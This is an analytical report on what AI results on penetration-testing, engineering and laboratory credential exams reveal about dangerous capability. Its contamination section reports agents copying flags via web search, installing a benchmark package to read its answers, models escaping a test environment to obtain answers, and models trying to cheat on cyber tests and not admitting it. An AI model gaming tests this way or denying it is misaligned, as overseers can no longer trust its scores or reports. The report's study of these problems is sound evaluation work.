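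Hack The Box concluded that human experts "still vastly outperform AI" in creative exploitation and long-horizon planning. The benchmark can't support that comparison, because models performed all 1,000 runs and no people attempted the challenges under the same conditions. Lin, Jones and colleagues also report evidence against the conclusion in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, where their agent ARTEMIS placed second overall in a comparison with ten professionals on a live network. Hack The Box also has a commercial interest, because it trains human testers and in December 2025 launched a product for testing AI agents (SiliconANGLE, 2025), which it used for this benchmark.

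Sonnet 4.5 nearly always failed the benchmark's hard challenges, while in azisaz's test its successor chained three flaws twice in a row. The newer model may have been better, but it also had a real browser, Burp Suite and a human who could nudge it, and PortSwigger's applications may be easier than Hack The Box's hard challenges. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so the gap between the two results does not reliably measure progress between models.

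### Why there is no official result

No AI system appears to have taken any of these three exams officially, at least in public. The main reason is that the providers certify people, and their rules are meant to ensure that the person who receives the credential did the work.

OffSec has the strictest exam rules. A candidate shows a government photo ID to a human proctor, scans the room with a webcam and shares every screen. The webcam must show the candidate's face and at least half of their body for the entire exam, including breaks. Under OffSec's AI policy, using a chatbot counts as both getting help from a third party and leaking exam content to one. OffSec's *Academic Policy* forbids candidates from misrepresenting their identity, so a person can't sit in front of the camera as a stand-in for a model. OffSec would have to waive several of its rules for an AI to take the exam officially.

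PortSwigger's checks are lighter. It verifies the candidate's identity by webcam, and a staff member told Chee (2024), in *Questions about Examity*, that the proctoring session could end at that point. Candidates must complete the exam without help from anyone and submit the project file in which Burp Suite stores their work. The rules on AI are less clear. When Smail (2024) asked on PortSwigger's forum whether candidates could use tools like ChatGPT, a staff member replied that the exam is open book and allows any books, notes or web resources. That could allow candidates to ask a chatbot a question, but it probably doesn't allow them to let an agent do the whole exam, since PortSwigger's *Frequently asked questions* says the ID check is to verify "that you yourself have achieved the certification".

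Someone may well have let a model do most of a real BSCP exam anyway, but they would have a strong reason to keep quiet, because PortSwigger permanently bans cheats and can revoke their certificates. The lack of official results is therefore very weak evidence about whether models could pass.

Hack The Box restricts AI testing on its practice targets as well as in its exams. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), in force since April, bars anyone from connecting an AI agent to its services or using its content to benchmark an AI system without an agreement with the company. PentesterLab, another training provider, has a similar ban. Anyone repeating Henke's study today would need Hack The Box's permission. The restrictions protect the providers' material and probably help keep solutions out of training data. But they also give Hack The Box, which sells AI testing, considerable control over who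 can check its results.

A few exams officially allow candidates to use AI. OffSec permits chatbots in the OSEE, which lasts almost three days. TCM Security's *AI Tools and Certification Exams* allows candidates to use AI, but not as a substitute for their own understanding, and requires them to state in their report where, why and how they used it. Passes under these rules show what a person and a model can do together, but without a baseline they don't measure uplift.

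An official sitting would still be worth arranging. The provider could set a new version of the exam that no one had written about, give the model the same time and materials as a human, and have its usual examiners grade the report without knowing who wrote it. That would settle most of the doubts about azisaz's result, but it would not change what the exam covers.

### How much of an attack a pass would show

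The table compares the stages of an intrusion with what each exam asks of a candidate.

| Stage of an intrusion | OSCP+ | BSCP | CPTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | No: OffSec assigns the machines. | No: PortSwigger assigns the applications. | No: a letter of engagement sets the scope. |
| Reconnaissance | Partly: candidates examine six assigned machines. | Partly: candidates explore applications with no deliberately hidden pages. | Mostly: candidates map a network within the agreed scope. |
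| Entry | Yes, on the stand-alone machines. The linked set comes with a password. | Yes, but only through web flaws. | Yes, through web applications and other exposed services. |
| Moving through the network | Partly: there are three linked machines, and a candidate can pass with only the first. | No: the tasks concern separate applications. | Yes: this is a large part of the exam. |
| Avoiding detection | No: stealth earns no points. | Very little: candidates have to get past weak filters. | No: flags and the report decide the result. |
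| Finding unknown flaws | Very little: published exploits are acceptable. | Partly: the applications are unfamiliar, but the types of flaw are not. | Partly: some flaws go beyond published exploits, but the designers planted them. |
| Causing harm | No: candidates read a proof file. | No: candidates read a secret file. | No: candidates submit flags and recommend fixes. |

All three exams concentrate on the technical middle of an attack. The stages of an attack aren't equally difficult, and their difficulty depends on the attacker's aim, so a pass doesn't demonstrate two or three sevenths of an attack. A criminal who will rob anyone can search for organisations that run a vulnerable program. Someone who wants to disrupt a particular power station can't switch targets, and may find that none of its exposed systems has a known flaw.

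Professional penetration testing involves more than the exams cover. SpecterOps' *Getting the Most Value Out of the OSCP* (2025) lists differences between the exam and real engagements, including that most engagements involve at least two consultants and regular contact with the client's managers, engineers and security staff. Some of these differences hardly matter to an intruder, who has no client to keep informed. The exams also omit things that matter much more to an intruder, most importantly defenders trying to stop the attack.

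Suppose a model always succeeds at the stages an exam covers but escapes notice only one time in ten. It would get a perfect exam score, but nine out of ten of its attacks on monitored networks would fail. It could still do harm, because if it could cheaply attack a thousand such networks, about a hundred attacks would succeed.

Claims about unknown flaws need particular care because researchers use the term "zero-day" loosely. It normally means a flaw the public doesn't know about. Henke discusses a study by Fang and colleagues in which agents running on GPT-4 Turbo exploited 53% of 15 vulnerabilities labelled zero-day. These flaws were public, although too recent for the model's training data, and the researchers gave the agents an official description of each one. The study therefore showed that the agents could exploit flaws that had been described to them, but not that they could find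 them. The BSCP is a better test of finding flaws because candidates have to search for them, although they know that the flaws are there and roughly what types to expect.

The last row of the table matters less for some harms than for others. An intruder with full control of a company's servers needs little further skill to copy or delete its files. But damaging industrial equipment usually takes specialist knowledge of that equipment, which none of these exams tests.

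If a model passed the OSCP+ alone, that would be strong evidence that it could take over neglected, unmonitored machines with known flaws. This is most of the technical work of attacking a small organisation with no security staff. A BSCP pass would show less, mainly that the model could get in through a badly built website. A CPTS pass would be the most worrying of the three, because the model would have had to get through a company-style network in a long series of steps. None of the three exams tests the hardest parts of an attack on a well-defended bank or power company.

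## Engineering and laboratory exams: written, simulated and physical tests

Passing a penetration-testing exam at least shows skill at part of a real attack. Engineering and laboratory science credentials certify people to keep structures standing and test results accurate, so passing their exams is less directly related to causing severe harm. Many of these engineering and laboratory exams are also written, even when the job is physical.

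### Engineering licences

Engineers in the United States usually take two exams to become licensed. The first, Fundamentals of Engineering (FE), is for recent graduates and students near the end of a degree. It has 110 questions and lasts five hours and 20 minutes, according to NCEES's *FE Exam*. The second, Principles and Practice of Engineering (PE), is for people with at least four years of work experience in their discipline. NCEES says it tests for "a minimum level of competency".

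Neither is a practical exam, because examinees only answer questions. The problems also specify details such as which beam matters and what load it carries, much of which working engineers have to determine themselves.

This exam format is acceptable for people because licensing boards normally also require a degree and several years of supervised work. An AI system that answers PE questions has met only the exam requirement, and a person would have shown practical skill through the other two.

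The exam conditions also suit a language model. PE Civil examinees get a reference handbook and the relevant design standards from NCEES as searchable files, and have about six minutes per question, so part of the challenge is finding the right clause quickly. In the first half of 2026, 62% of first-time candidates passed the structural version of PE Civil and 55% passed the chemical engineering exam. Time pressure probably explains some of the failures, and it would hardly affect a model that can read a whole standard in seconds.

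### AI on written engineering questions

When GPT-4 was new, it scored 70.9% on a set of FE-style questions and 46.2% on a PE-style set. Later models have done better on comparable material. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Master Construction Management (CM)?*, collected 689 multiple-choice questions from the official study guides for four US construction management exams. GPT-4o answered 82% correctly and Claude 3.7 83%, against a typical pass mark of 70%. The guides are proprietary, so the models are less likely to have seen the questions in training.

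Both models scored about nine percentage points lower on questions that needed several steps of reasoning. They did far worse on questions that referred to a figure, at around 40%, but there were only nine of these. The largest of the four exams supplied 489 questions, none with a figure. The industry relies on drawings, so the 83% is limited as a measure because it almost entirely reflects how well the models read text and tables.

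*Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams in Electrical and Computer Engineering* (2026) provides better evidence that models struggle with figures. It used 433 questions from a national exam, many of which require reading a circuit diagram or waveform. Every model did worse on the questions with figures, and switching between Persian and English made little difference.

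Researchers sometimes remove such questions before testing. In *Can LLMs Assist Computer Education?*, Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2025) began with 380 practice questions for the CCNA, an entry-level networking credential from Cisco, and dropped the ones with images, leaving 199. DeepSeek-V3 answered 145 of the 166 single-answer questions correctly, or 87%, but this score does not measure performance on the nearly half of the question bank that the researchers left out.

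Text-only tests may be close to saturation, the point at which they no longer distinguish the top models. The *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026) has more than 57,000 items across nine engineering fields. GPT-5 was among the models that scored above 4.30 out of 5. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1 were only 0.02 standard deviations apart, a negligible difference. Much smaller models did far worse, so the benchmark still separates weak models from strong ones.

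More recent scores are harder to compare with a licensing exam. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 73 on Artificial Analysis' *Engineering Index*, but the index combines knowledge of civil, electrical and mechanical engineering with coding and general office work, and it has no pass mark. Even so, the best models of late 2026 would probably pass the FE, since much older models did well on similar questions.

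### Exams on working computer systems

Systems engineers, who run servers and networks, have practical exams. Red Hat, a software company, gives candidates for its system administrator credential real tasks on a computer, without internet access or notes. Their configurations earn credit only if they still work after a reboot.

The Certified Kubernetes Administrator (CKA) exam is similar. Kubernetes is a program for running applications across many machines. According to the Linux Foundation's *Important Instructions*, candidates have two hours to complete 15 to 20 tasks from the command line. The pass mark is 66%, according to *CKA*, a set of personal study notes.

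Cisco requires an eight-hour, in-person, hands-on exam for the CCIE, its expert-level networking credential. It also sells a simulated version, with three hours of network design and five hours of building and running the network. Cisco's *Graded Labs* says the scenarios are very similar to those in the real exam, but that the labs "do not predict, guarantee, or imply success" on it. The disclaimer is partly legal protection, but people who report an AI system's result on a practice exam often infer that the system would do similarly well on the real one, which Cisco doesn't claim for its own customers.

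Red Hat (2025) reports the clearest AI result on this kind of material. The company tested OpenShift Lightspeed, a GPT-4-based assistant built into its version of Kubernetes, on 22 tasks similar to those in its OpenShift administrator exam. A Red Hat employee pasted in each question, often with a template file, and gave the reply full marks, half marks or none. The assistant scored 77%, above the exam's pass mark of 70%.

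However, the assistant only wrote instructions, and Red Hat did not turn on the feature that lets it read the state of the cluster (the group of machines that OpenShift manages). One reply given half marks included a command that failed when the tester ran it. Another set new limits but erased those from the previous task, which the tester had already marked as correct. A third would have worked, as its only fault was a harmless extra step.

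Whether GPT-4 "passed" depends on the grading rule. Fifteen of the 22 replies earned full marks, and counting only those gives 68%, just below the pass mark. An examiner who inspected the finished cluster would probably have accepted the reply with the extra step but rejected the task whose limits had disappeared, which also gives a result close to 70%.

The text-only format also limited the assistant, which could not see an error message and try again as a candidate at a keyboard can. *NetArena* (2025) lets models do this in a simulated Kubernetes network. The software runs the model's command, reports which connections now work and lets the model revise its diagnosis. With the same feedback, GPT-4 might have fixed the failed command. But it would also have had to find the template files itself, and the tester noticed that replies were better when a file came with the question.

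Exams like the CKA tell candidates what to do, whereas an administrator with a broken system often has to find out what is wrong. Artificial Analysis tests diagnosis with an IBM dataset in which models read logs and trace dependencies to find the cause of a Kubernetes failure. Claude Opus 4.7 came first with 47%. Stronger models have come out since, but the score suggests that diagnosis was difficult for models that would have found most of Red Hat's 22 tasks easy.

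Written exams on the same products can misrepresent practical skill. *CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions from several vendors' security credentials, using 80% as a typical pass mark. The top models passed on Cisco material, but the best score was 62.4% on questions about configuring products from Fortinet, a maker of security hardware. The models had to answer from memory, whereas an agent working on a real device could read the manual.

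The comparison with the 80% mark is also doubtful. Keppler and colleagues collected the questions from websites where candidates share exam material, and note that people tend to post questions they found difficult or surprising. A model could score below 80% on such a collection and still pass the actual exam.

### Computer-aided design

Some design credentials also require practical exams. Dassault Systèmes, which makes the design program SOLIDWORKS, has candidates build parts in the program and report properties such as mass, which will be wrong if the geometry is wrong. This allows automatic grading, and it would work equally well for a model that could operate the software.

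The available AI results come from research benchmarks. *CivilCADBench* (2026) tests whether models can read and produce sets of civil engineering drawings. Each wrong option in the reading questions matches a particular mistake, such as taking a value from the wrong sheet. Follow-up questions test whether the model can read the value and whether it can match it to the right object. A licensing exam gives only a total score, so it can't show why a candidate went wrong.

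Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers 122 professional tasks from 55 sub-industries. The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%* reports that they include 3D modelling in Siemens NX, an engineering design program. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a pass rate of 45.9% and an average score of 77.4%, so it often completes most of a task but gets something wrong. An exam with partial credit and a pass mark of 70% might pass such a candidate. Whether a mostly correct design is usable depends on the error, since a machine part with one wrong dimension may not fit.

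The table compares what the models had to produce in the main tests.

| Test | Best result | Pass mark | What the model produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction management questions (Xiong and colleagues) | Claude 3.7: 83% of 689 | 70% | A choice of answer |
| CCNA questions without images (Xiao and colleagues) | DeepSeek-V3: 87% of 166 | Not stated | A choice of answer |
| Fortinet configuration questions (Keppler and colleagues) | 62.4% | About 80% | A choice of answer |
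| OpenShift exam-style tasks (Red Hat) | GPT-4: 77% of 22 | 70% | Written instructions and files |
| Kubernetes failures (Artificial Analysis) | Claude Opus 4.7: 47% | None | A diagnosis, after investigating |
| Professional software tasks (Snorkel AI) | Gemini 4 Carbon: 45.9% of 122 | None | Finished work |

Scores are lower on tests that required the model to do more, but different models took different tests, and the tests that required more may also have harder content. The table therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from the format.

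### Which harms an engineering pass could bear on

Engineering licences exist to prevent harm. NCEES's *2026 Fundamentals of Engineering*, a survey about what the FE exam should cover, describes its subject as the knowledge graduates need to protect the public's health, safety and welfare. A structural engineer shows that a design meets a code with a margin for error. A saboteur would need some means of damaging a particular existing structure and knowledge of that structure, including its actual condition and how to reach it, none of which the PE exam tests.

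The skill is also common. Judging by NCEES's figures, about a thousand people passed the structural PE at their first attempt in the first half of 2026. If ordinary structural competence were the main barrier to attacks on bridges, that barrier would already be low. Weapons programmes face other constraints that no licensing exam covers, such as obtaining materials and testing prototypes.

There is also a reasonable case for concern about engineering skill in AI models. The calculations engineers use to keep a structure standing also show what would make it fall, and chemical engineers study runaway reactions in order to prevent them. NCEES offers PE exams in chemical engineering, control systems, electrical power and nuclear engineering, which all have more potential for severe harm than road design. Engineers are plentiful, but very few would help a stranger plan an attack, and some would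 report the request. A model whose safeguards fail could give a malicious novice the help those engineers would refuse.

Passing the PE exam is weak evidence that a model is dangerous. It shows that the model has general technical knowledge that many projects need, including harmful ones. A model that failed basic mechanics would be a poor assistant for weapons engineering, so failures were once useful evidence for risk assessors. Strong models probably pass now, so assessors can no longer use the exam to distinguish models that could give serious help from those that could not.

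The systems engineering exams are more relevant, at least to cyberattacks. Red Hat's 22 tasks included giving a group administrator rights and opening an application to outside traffic, both of which an intruder who has taken over an administrator's account may want to do. These exams barely test the ability to break in, but they cover the ordinary administrative work an attacker would do afterward, which penetration-testing exams test only in part.

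Attacks on power or water systems require more specialised knowledge. Keppler and colleagues included questions on ISA/IEC 62443, a set of security standards for industrial control systems, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed, with 81%. They warn that models could give operators unreliable advice. The models that failed may still be dangerous to such systems, because the questions cover the terms and procedures of a defensive standard, which an attacker can ignore. Many of them passed a test of general concepts in industrial security, which are probably more useful to an attacker.

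### What laboratory credentials check at the bench

The ASCP's exam for medical laboratory scientists is multiple choice, but candidates usually need a degree and either an accredited training programme or experience in a clinical laboratory before they can take it. During that training or work, supervisors see them handle samples and run instruments. As with engineering licences, a model that takes the exam skips the practical part of the process.

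British apprenticeships include some bench work in the assessment, as in the three-hour Skills for Health practical. A language model could only advise the candidate, and an experienced technician could pass while ignoring the advice.

Even passing a real bench exam would show only some of the skills that matter for biological weapons. Clinical technicians need to be careful and consistent, but they mostly follow established procedures on maintained equipment and can ask colleagues about odd results. Someone trying to do dangerous work in secret would have less support and would need to recover from failures that no procedure covers, so evaluators are more interested in troubleshooting than in routine technique.

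### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is what people know how to do but have not put, or cannot put, into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." In laboratories, tacit knowledge includes knowing how hard to shake a tube and how to recognize healthy cells under a microscope.

In 1974, the sociologist Harry Collins published a study of scientists who were trying to build a new type of laser. He found no laboratory that had succeeded using published descriptions alone. The successful groups had all been in personal contact with people who had already built one. Some of what they needed was simple to state, but nobody had thought to write it down.

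Collins later separated this kind of knowledge from bodily skills, such as riding a bicycle. The distinction is useful for judging AI systems. A model may well learn the unwritten tips, because people eventually share them in forums, theses and the details of methods sections, and it can explain them to a beginner at any time. But it can't give the beginner steady hands, and reading about a technique is no substitute for repeated practice.

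Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that tacit knowledge was a major obstacle even for well-funded state programmes, which struggled to transfer skills between teams. If so, written instructions from a model would remove less of the difficulty than they seem to. The history is weaker evidence about how much a patient tutor could shorten the learning, because those programmes had nothing similar.

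Turning a bench practical into text or images removes the physical skill and much of the need to notice problems. At a bench, a technician has to realise that something is wrong before looking for the cause. A question that describes a failed experiment removes that step. A photograph helps to test visual judgement, but someone has already picked out the relevant dish. A wrong answer in a written test also loses only one mark, whereas choosing the wrong explanation at a bench may waste a week and use up the remaining material.

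### Written substitutes for bench work

The Virology Capabilities Test is the best-known written test of practical laboratory knowledge. Jasper Götting and colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and other institutions published it in 2025. Dozens of virologists with doctorates contributed to its 322 questions about problems that arise in laboratory work, which often include an image. The aim was to cover knowledge that working virologists need but rarely find in textbooks.

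The expert baseline is unusually demanding because the virologists answered questions matched to their own specialities and had access to the internet. They averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of them. A few months later, xAI reported a score of about 60% for Grok 4, and newer models may well have scored higher.

A score of 22% does not mean that the virologists were wrong about most of what they read. Each question presents several statements, and a candidate earns the mark only by selecting every true one and no false ones. Suppose a candidate judges each statement correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others. On a question with $n$ statements, the chance of earning the mark is

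$$P(\text{mark}) = p^n$$

If every question had five statements, the experts' 22.1% would correspond to judging about 74% of statements correctly, and o3's 43.8% to about 85%. These figures are only illustrative, because real questions vary in length and a candidate who misunderstands a problem will probably get several statements wrong together. But they show how the scoring rule can turn a moderate advantage into a doubled score.

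The comparison with experts still matters because a novice with a laboratory problem can't usually consult a virologist who specialises in it, and on this evidence a model would often give better written advice than that virologist. But virologists can also do the laboratory work, and the test doesn't measure the abilities in which they most clearly exceed a chatbot. The claim that a model "outperforms expert virologists" is therefore misleading unless it is limited to written answers.

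LAB-Bench covers a wider range of biology. FutureHouse, a research non-profit, released it in 2024 with more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on tasks such as reading figures, searching databases and working with DNA sequences. At release, human biologists outperformed the models in most categories. Much of the benchmark tests the desk work of research, which a model can do directly, so testing those parts in writing loses little validity.

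LAB-Bench's ProtocolQA section is closer to laboratory work. The question writers took published laboratory procedures, introduced errors and asked what change would fix the result. OpenAI later rewrote 108 of these multiple-choice questions as short-answer questions and collected a new baseline from 19 scientists with doctorates and laboratory experience. The new format is more realistic because scientists troubleshooting a failed experiment don't have a list of possible answers to choose from.

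Igor Ivanov's *BioLP-bench* (2024) gives even fewer hints. A model receives a procedure that contains harmless changes and a mistake that would make the procedure fail, and it has to find the mistake. Human experts found it about 38% of the time. The models Ivanov first tested did worse, but in 2025 xAI reported 47% for Grok 4.

These tests give good evidence that models can diagnose many problems from a written description, a skill much more relevant to biological misuse than those the ASCP's exam tests. They can't show whether a novice would describe the problem accurately, understand the advice and carry it out. Only a study in which people do the physical work can test that, and the research group Active Site has run one with novices.

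Laboratory robots let examiners test a model at a bench without relying on a person's hands. In *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (2023), Daniil Boiko and colleagues connected GPT-4 to automated laboratory equipment, and the system planned and carried out standard chemical reactions. An examiner could judge such a system by its product, just as a welder is judged by a test piece. But people had chosen and set up the equipment, and the robot could perform only the operations its designers had provided. A pass would therefore be strong evidence about what a model could do in a well-equipped automated laboratory, but much weaker evidence about what it could help a novice do in a spare room.

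## Leaked answers and recognised tests

A model can carry out every step of an exam itself and still pass because it had already seen the answers. This contamination is a particular problem with credential exams because training companies publish a lot of material resembling the exam for candidates to practise on.

### How a model can have met the exam

Leaked questions are the simplest route to an inflated score on a written exam. Candidates post the questions they remember on public websites, such as those Keppler and colleagues drew on. Developers train models on much of the public web, so the training data may well include these questions and their answers.

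For practical exams, the equivalent of a leaked answer is a walkthrough, a step-by-step account of how someone broke into a particular machine. OffSec (2021) added five retired OSCP exam machines to the practice labs for its course. OffSec (2022) published the information needed to compromise 11 of the lab machines, and candidates have written many walkthroughs of similar machines elsewhere.

Courses also resemble the exams. OffSec's labs simulate penetration tests, and SpecterOps recommends finishing them before attempting the exam. *LainKusanagi list of OSCP like machines*, compiled by a candidate, catalogues practice machines from other companies that resemble OffSec's. A model that has never been exposed to an exam machine may therefore have been trained on solutions to similar ones.

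A model with internet access can also look for answers during the test. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) gave an existing hacking agent a web search tool and tested the agent on a well-known collection of CTFs from 2017 to 2023. Its success rate rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. The logs contained 71 attempts to use existing solutions, and in 63 of them the agent copied the flag directly. In one run, it installed the benchmark's software package, which contained every answer, and printed the flag it needed.

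The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the same behaviour in its test logs in 2025. Agents had also found a solution accidentally left in a configuration file, so cutting off the internet doesn't always solve the problem. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models that escaped their test environment in July 2026 also obtained answers to a hacking benchmark.

Successful copying was rare in CAISI's data, at an estimated minimum of 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of 40 CTFs. Lee and colleagues probably found so much more copying because they told their agent to begin with a web search and used older challenges with many published solutions. The 0.3% figure may not hold for newer models, since only GPT-5 and o3, which were among the most capable models in the sample, copied answers successfully on Cybench.

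### Why practice counts for people but not for models

Nobody objects when a human candidate studies old machines. OffSec's *PEN-200 Onboarding* recommends 200 to 300 hours or more in the labs and tells learners that "Google is your friend." OffSec (2021) reports that students who break into more lab machines are more likely to pass the exam.

The difference lies mainly in what an examiner can infer from a pass, not in fairness. If a person breaks into six unfamiliar machines, the examiner can infer that they would manage many others. The inference still holds for people who have practised, because they forget most details of the machines they have studied and have to rely on general lessons. It would fail for someone who had memorised solutions to those six machines, which is why providers keep live exams secret and change them. LainKusanagi took the OSCP twice and got completely different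 machines each time.

Models can retain far more of what they read than human candidates can, including exact commands and flags. Testers also have to rely on practice versions and retired machines, whose solutions are the most likely to be public. AI results therefore come from the material that provides the weakest evidence of capability. Azisaz's result on the Burp Suite practice exams is an example.

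### An attacker's model has read the same material

For a risk assessor, however, it hardly matters whether a model worked out an attack or remembered it. A criminal who uses a model gets everything it has memorised. If it remembers how to exploit an old flaw in a popular program, it can use that knowledge against anyone who hasn't installed the fix. The criminal may also let the model search the web. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) allowed internet access in some of its cyber tests because a capable human attacker would have it.

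The reply holds for some memories and fails for others.

| What the model remembers | Effect on the exam | Use against a real target |
|---|---|---|
| The flag | The model passes without an attack. | None: real targets have no flag to submit. |
| The steps for one exam machine | The model skips the search for a way in. | Little, unless the target has the same combination of flaws. |
| An exploit for one version of a program | The model can attack any exam machine that runs it. | Considerable: it works wherever that version is unpatched and reachable. |
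| A general technique | The model does better on many exams. | Considerable: the model can adapt it to new targets. |

Knowing exploits and techniques is part of the ability that makes a model dangerous, so remembering them isn't a source of construct-irrelevant variance. Removing all remembered knowledge from a test would make the model look less dangerous than it is.

A memorised walkthrough is different because it removes the need to choose where to look. Henke's work on Hack The Box machines suggested that this choice was one of the hardest parts for an agent. A real company might run fifty programs, two of which have exploitable flaws, and nobody has published a walkthrough of its network. A model that passes the exam by following a remembered route could still fail there. The total score doesn't show which kind of memory the model used, so it isn't enough to judge how strongly a pass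 indicates danger.

### Rewording the questions

One way to detect memorised answers is to change the questions and see whether the score falls. *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (Ul Haq and Cabot, 2026) did this with written exams for software testers. It tested 60 models on 30 sample exams from the International Software Testing Qualifications Board, with 1,171 multiple-choice questions in total. Two models, an August 2025 version of GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, reached the 65% pass mark on every exam.

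The sample exams and their answers are freely available online. To check for memorisation, Ul Haq and Cabot took 87 questions that GPT-5 and Gemini had each answered correctly and altered them in six ways. They replaced words with synonyms, added one or several irrelevant sentences, reordered the options, added wrong options, or replaced every option with a wrong one and added "none of the above". This produced 515 altered questions per model. GPT-5 answered 93.6% of them correctly and Gemini 91.5%, compared with 100% on the originals by design.

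These drops are small, and memorisation need not explain all of them. If some of the original correct answers were lucky, repeating the same questions would also have produced a few errors. The "none of the above" change caused 12 of GPT-5's 33 errors, and it arguably creates a different and harder question.

However, the changes were too small to rule out memorisation. In one example, "which of the following statements" became "which of the given claims", and the rest of the question stayed the same. A model that had memorised the original question would very likely recognise the new version. The study gives good evidence that the two models did not depend on exact wording or the order of the options, but they may still have learned the answers from the published papers.

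Testers can alter a practical exam more thoroughly, for instance by changing the passwords and network addresses or replacing one flaw with another of the same type. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) builds this kind of change into its grading. It tests whether models can turn known flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome, into working attacks. The grader runs each submission three times and changes secret values and memory locations between runs. In the main experiment, 429 submissions contained fixed memory addresses, and none earned credit.

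This prevents a model from pasting in an old answer, but a remembered method would still work. Lee and Brumley say they can't prove that no model had memorised a solution, but that the agents appeared to draw on general techniques, as a human researcher would.

### Testing on newer tasks

Lee, Bae and Yun entered agents in five live hacking contests in 2025, because a model can't have trained on tasks that didn't exist when its training ended. They tested three models, each with two scaffolds. The agents averaged 6.3% success on the live challenges, compared with 14.4% on an older collection.

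The old challenges may simply have been easier. The contests had broadly similar difficulty ratings on CTFtime, a site that tracks hacking competitions, but those ratings are crude and apply to whole events. Lee and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of contamination by telling the models not to use prior knowledge of the challenges. The average success rate of two models on the old collection fell from 13.6% to 9.7%. That result is hard to interpret, because a model may be unable to ignore what it has learned, or may also ignore useful general knowledge. The three models ranked in the same order on the old and new challenges, so contamination may distort comparisons between models less than it distorts their scores.

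A more recent example has a much larger gap. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench. The benchmark contains 41 flaws, all reported in 2024 or later and since fixed, and the model receives the code of each fix, which shows roughly where the flaw was. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports the same score and says the company then built a newer version "due to contamination concerns". Astra scored 39.0% on this version, which contains 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026.

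It is tempting to conclude that 61 points of the original score came from memory. However, the newer test differs in more than its dates. A success requires arbitrary code execution, meaning that the attacker can run any code they like, and the targets include official releases of Chrome. OpenAI warns that some of the 20 flaws may not allow this at all, so even a perfect attacker might score below 100%. With so few flaws, chance matters as well. If each flaw were a single pass-or-fail trial, the standard error would be

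$$\sqrt{\frac{0.39 \times 0.61}{20}} \approx 0.11$$

or 11 percentage points. That is much too small to explain the gap, but it makes 39% a rough figure.

Other models' results don't settle the question either. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model for cybersecurity, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. OpenAI attributes the 5.5% to a limit of 300 turns, each a round of thinking and using a tool, and says Sol reached 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. Sol fell by more than Astra on either figure. This pattern could result from harder tasks, or from contamination if both models had seen material about the older flaws.

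A model trained before any of the flaws became public would help separate the two explanations. Its scores on the two sets would differ only because of difficulty and chance. If $O$ is a model's score on the original set and $R$ its score on the recent one, then

$$\text{contamination} \approx (O_{\text{Astra}} - R_{\text{Astra}}) - (O_{\text{early}} - R_{\text{early}})$$

Such an early model would probably score close to zero on both sets, so the comparison would reveal very little. Having skilled people attempt both sets would be more informative, though expensive.

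Some evidence also suggests that memory alone was not enough for the original set. When Lee and Brumley published the benchmark in May 2026, accounts of the flaws were already public. Yet of the eight publicly available models they tested, only GPT-5.5 achieved arbitrary code execution, and on only one flaw. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was not then public, achieved it on 18. If seeing published accounts had been enough, the public models should have done better. Astra may have had more exposure, since Lee and Brumley released their code and the public models' transcripts, but much of its improvement was probably real.

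The lower score is more useful for judging danger than the 100% score, which hid the difference between old and new flaws. Astra would be worrying on either score. It turned a substantial share of recent, serious browser flaws into working attacks. During the test it also found and used two unreported flaws, which it can't have memorised from published accounts.

### Tracing how a model got the flag

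Fresh tasks reduce contamination but don't show how a model reached a particular answer. To find out, testers need to read the log of its commands and their results. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analysed the logs of 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 CTFs. Two AI models from different companies labelled each step and identified the first real attack on the target. The researchers then checked whether the flag appeared before or after that attack, and people reviewed the cases where it first appeared in the tested model's reasoning.

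Of the 1,056 flags the agents recovered, 72.9% were supported by an executed attack. For another 10.9%, the agent had deduced the flag, and human reviewers accepted its reasoning. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support. Security researchers rechecked a sample of 92 cases and agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that an attack was genuine and 86.7% of the verdicts that no attack had taken place.

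Leaked answers accounted for only a small share of the unsupported flags. The task itself exposed 151 of them, which the agent could read without attacking anything. Only 17 came from memory or an outside source. In one of these cases, DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't download the program it was supposed to examine, but it described the challenge as "well-known" and produced the correct flag. In another, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach its target and found the organisers' published solution instead.

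Examiners could stop a model from recalling an old flag by writing new questions, but this wouldn't help if the new exam also left its flags in plain view. On Cybench, 31.0% of recovered flags were unsupported, compared with 8.6% on the cleanest of the four benchmarks. Counting only flags backed by an executed attack lowered the models' scores by 17.4% to 22.6% and changed their ranking.

These corrections may be slightly too harsh. Milner and colleagues acknowledge that on a very easy challenge, a genuine attack can look like a shortcut. A model that takes a shortcut may also be able to carry out the attack, so an unsupported flag leaves open whether the model has that ability.

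Checking logs takes work because the same command can be legitimate analysis in one task and a shortcut in another. Milner and colleagues tried a simple detector that looked for suspicious words in the command that first revealed the flag. It marked 28.2% of the flags backed by an attack and 29.0% of the unsupported ones, so it was practically useless. Asking the model isn't a dependable substitute, because AISI found that every model it checked for cheating in cyber tests had tried to cheat, and that the models did not reliably admit this when asked.

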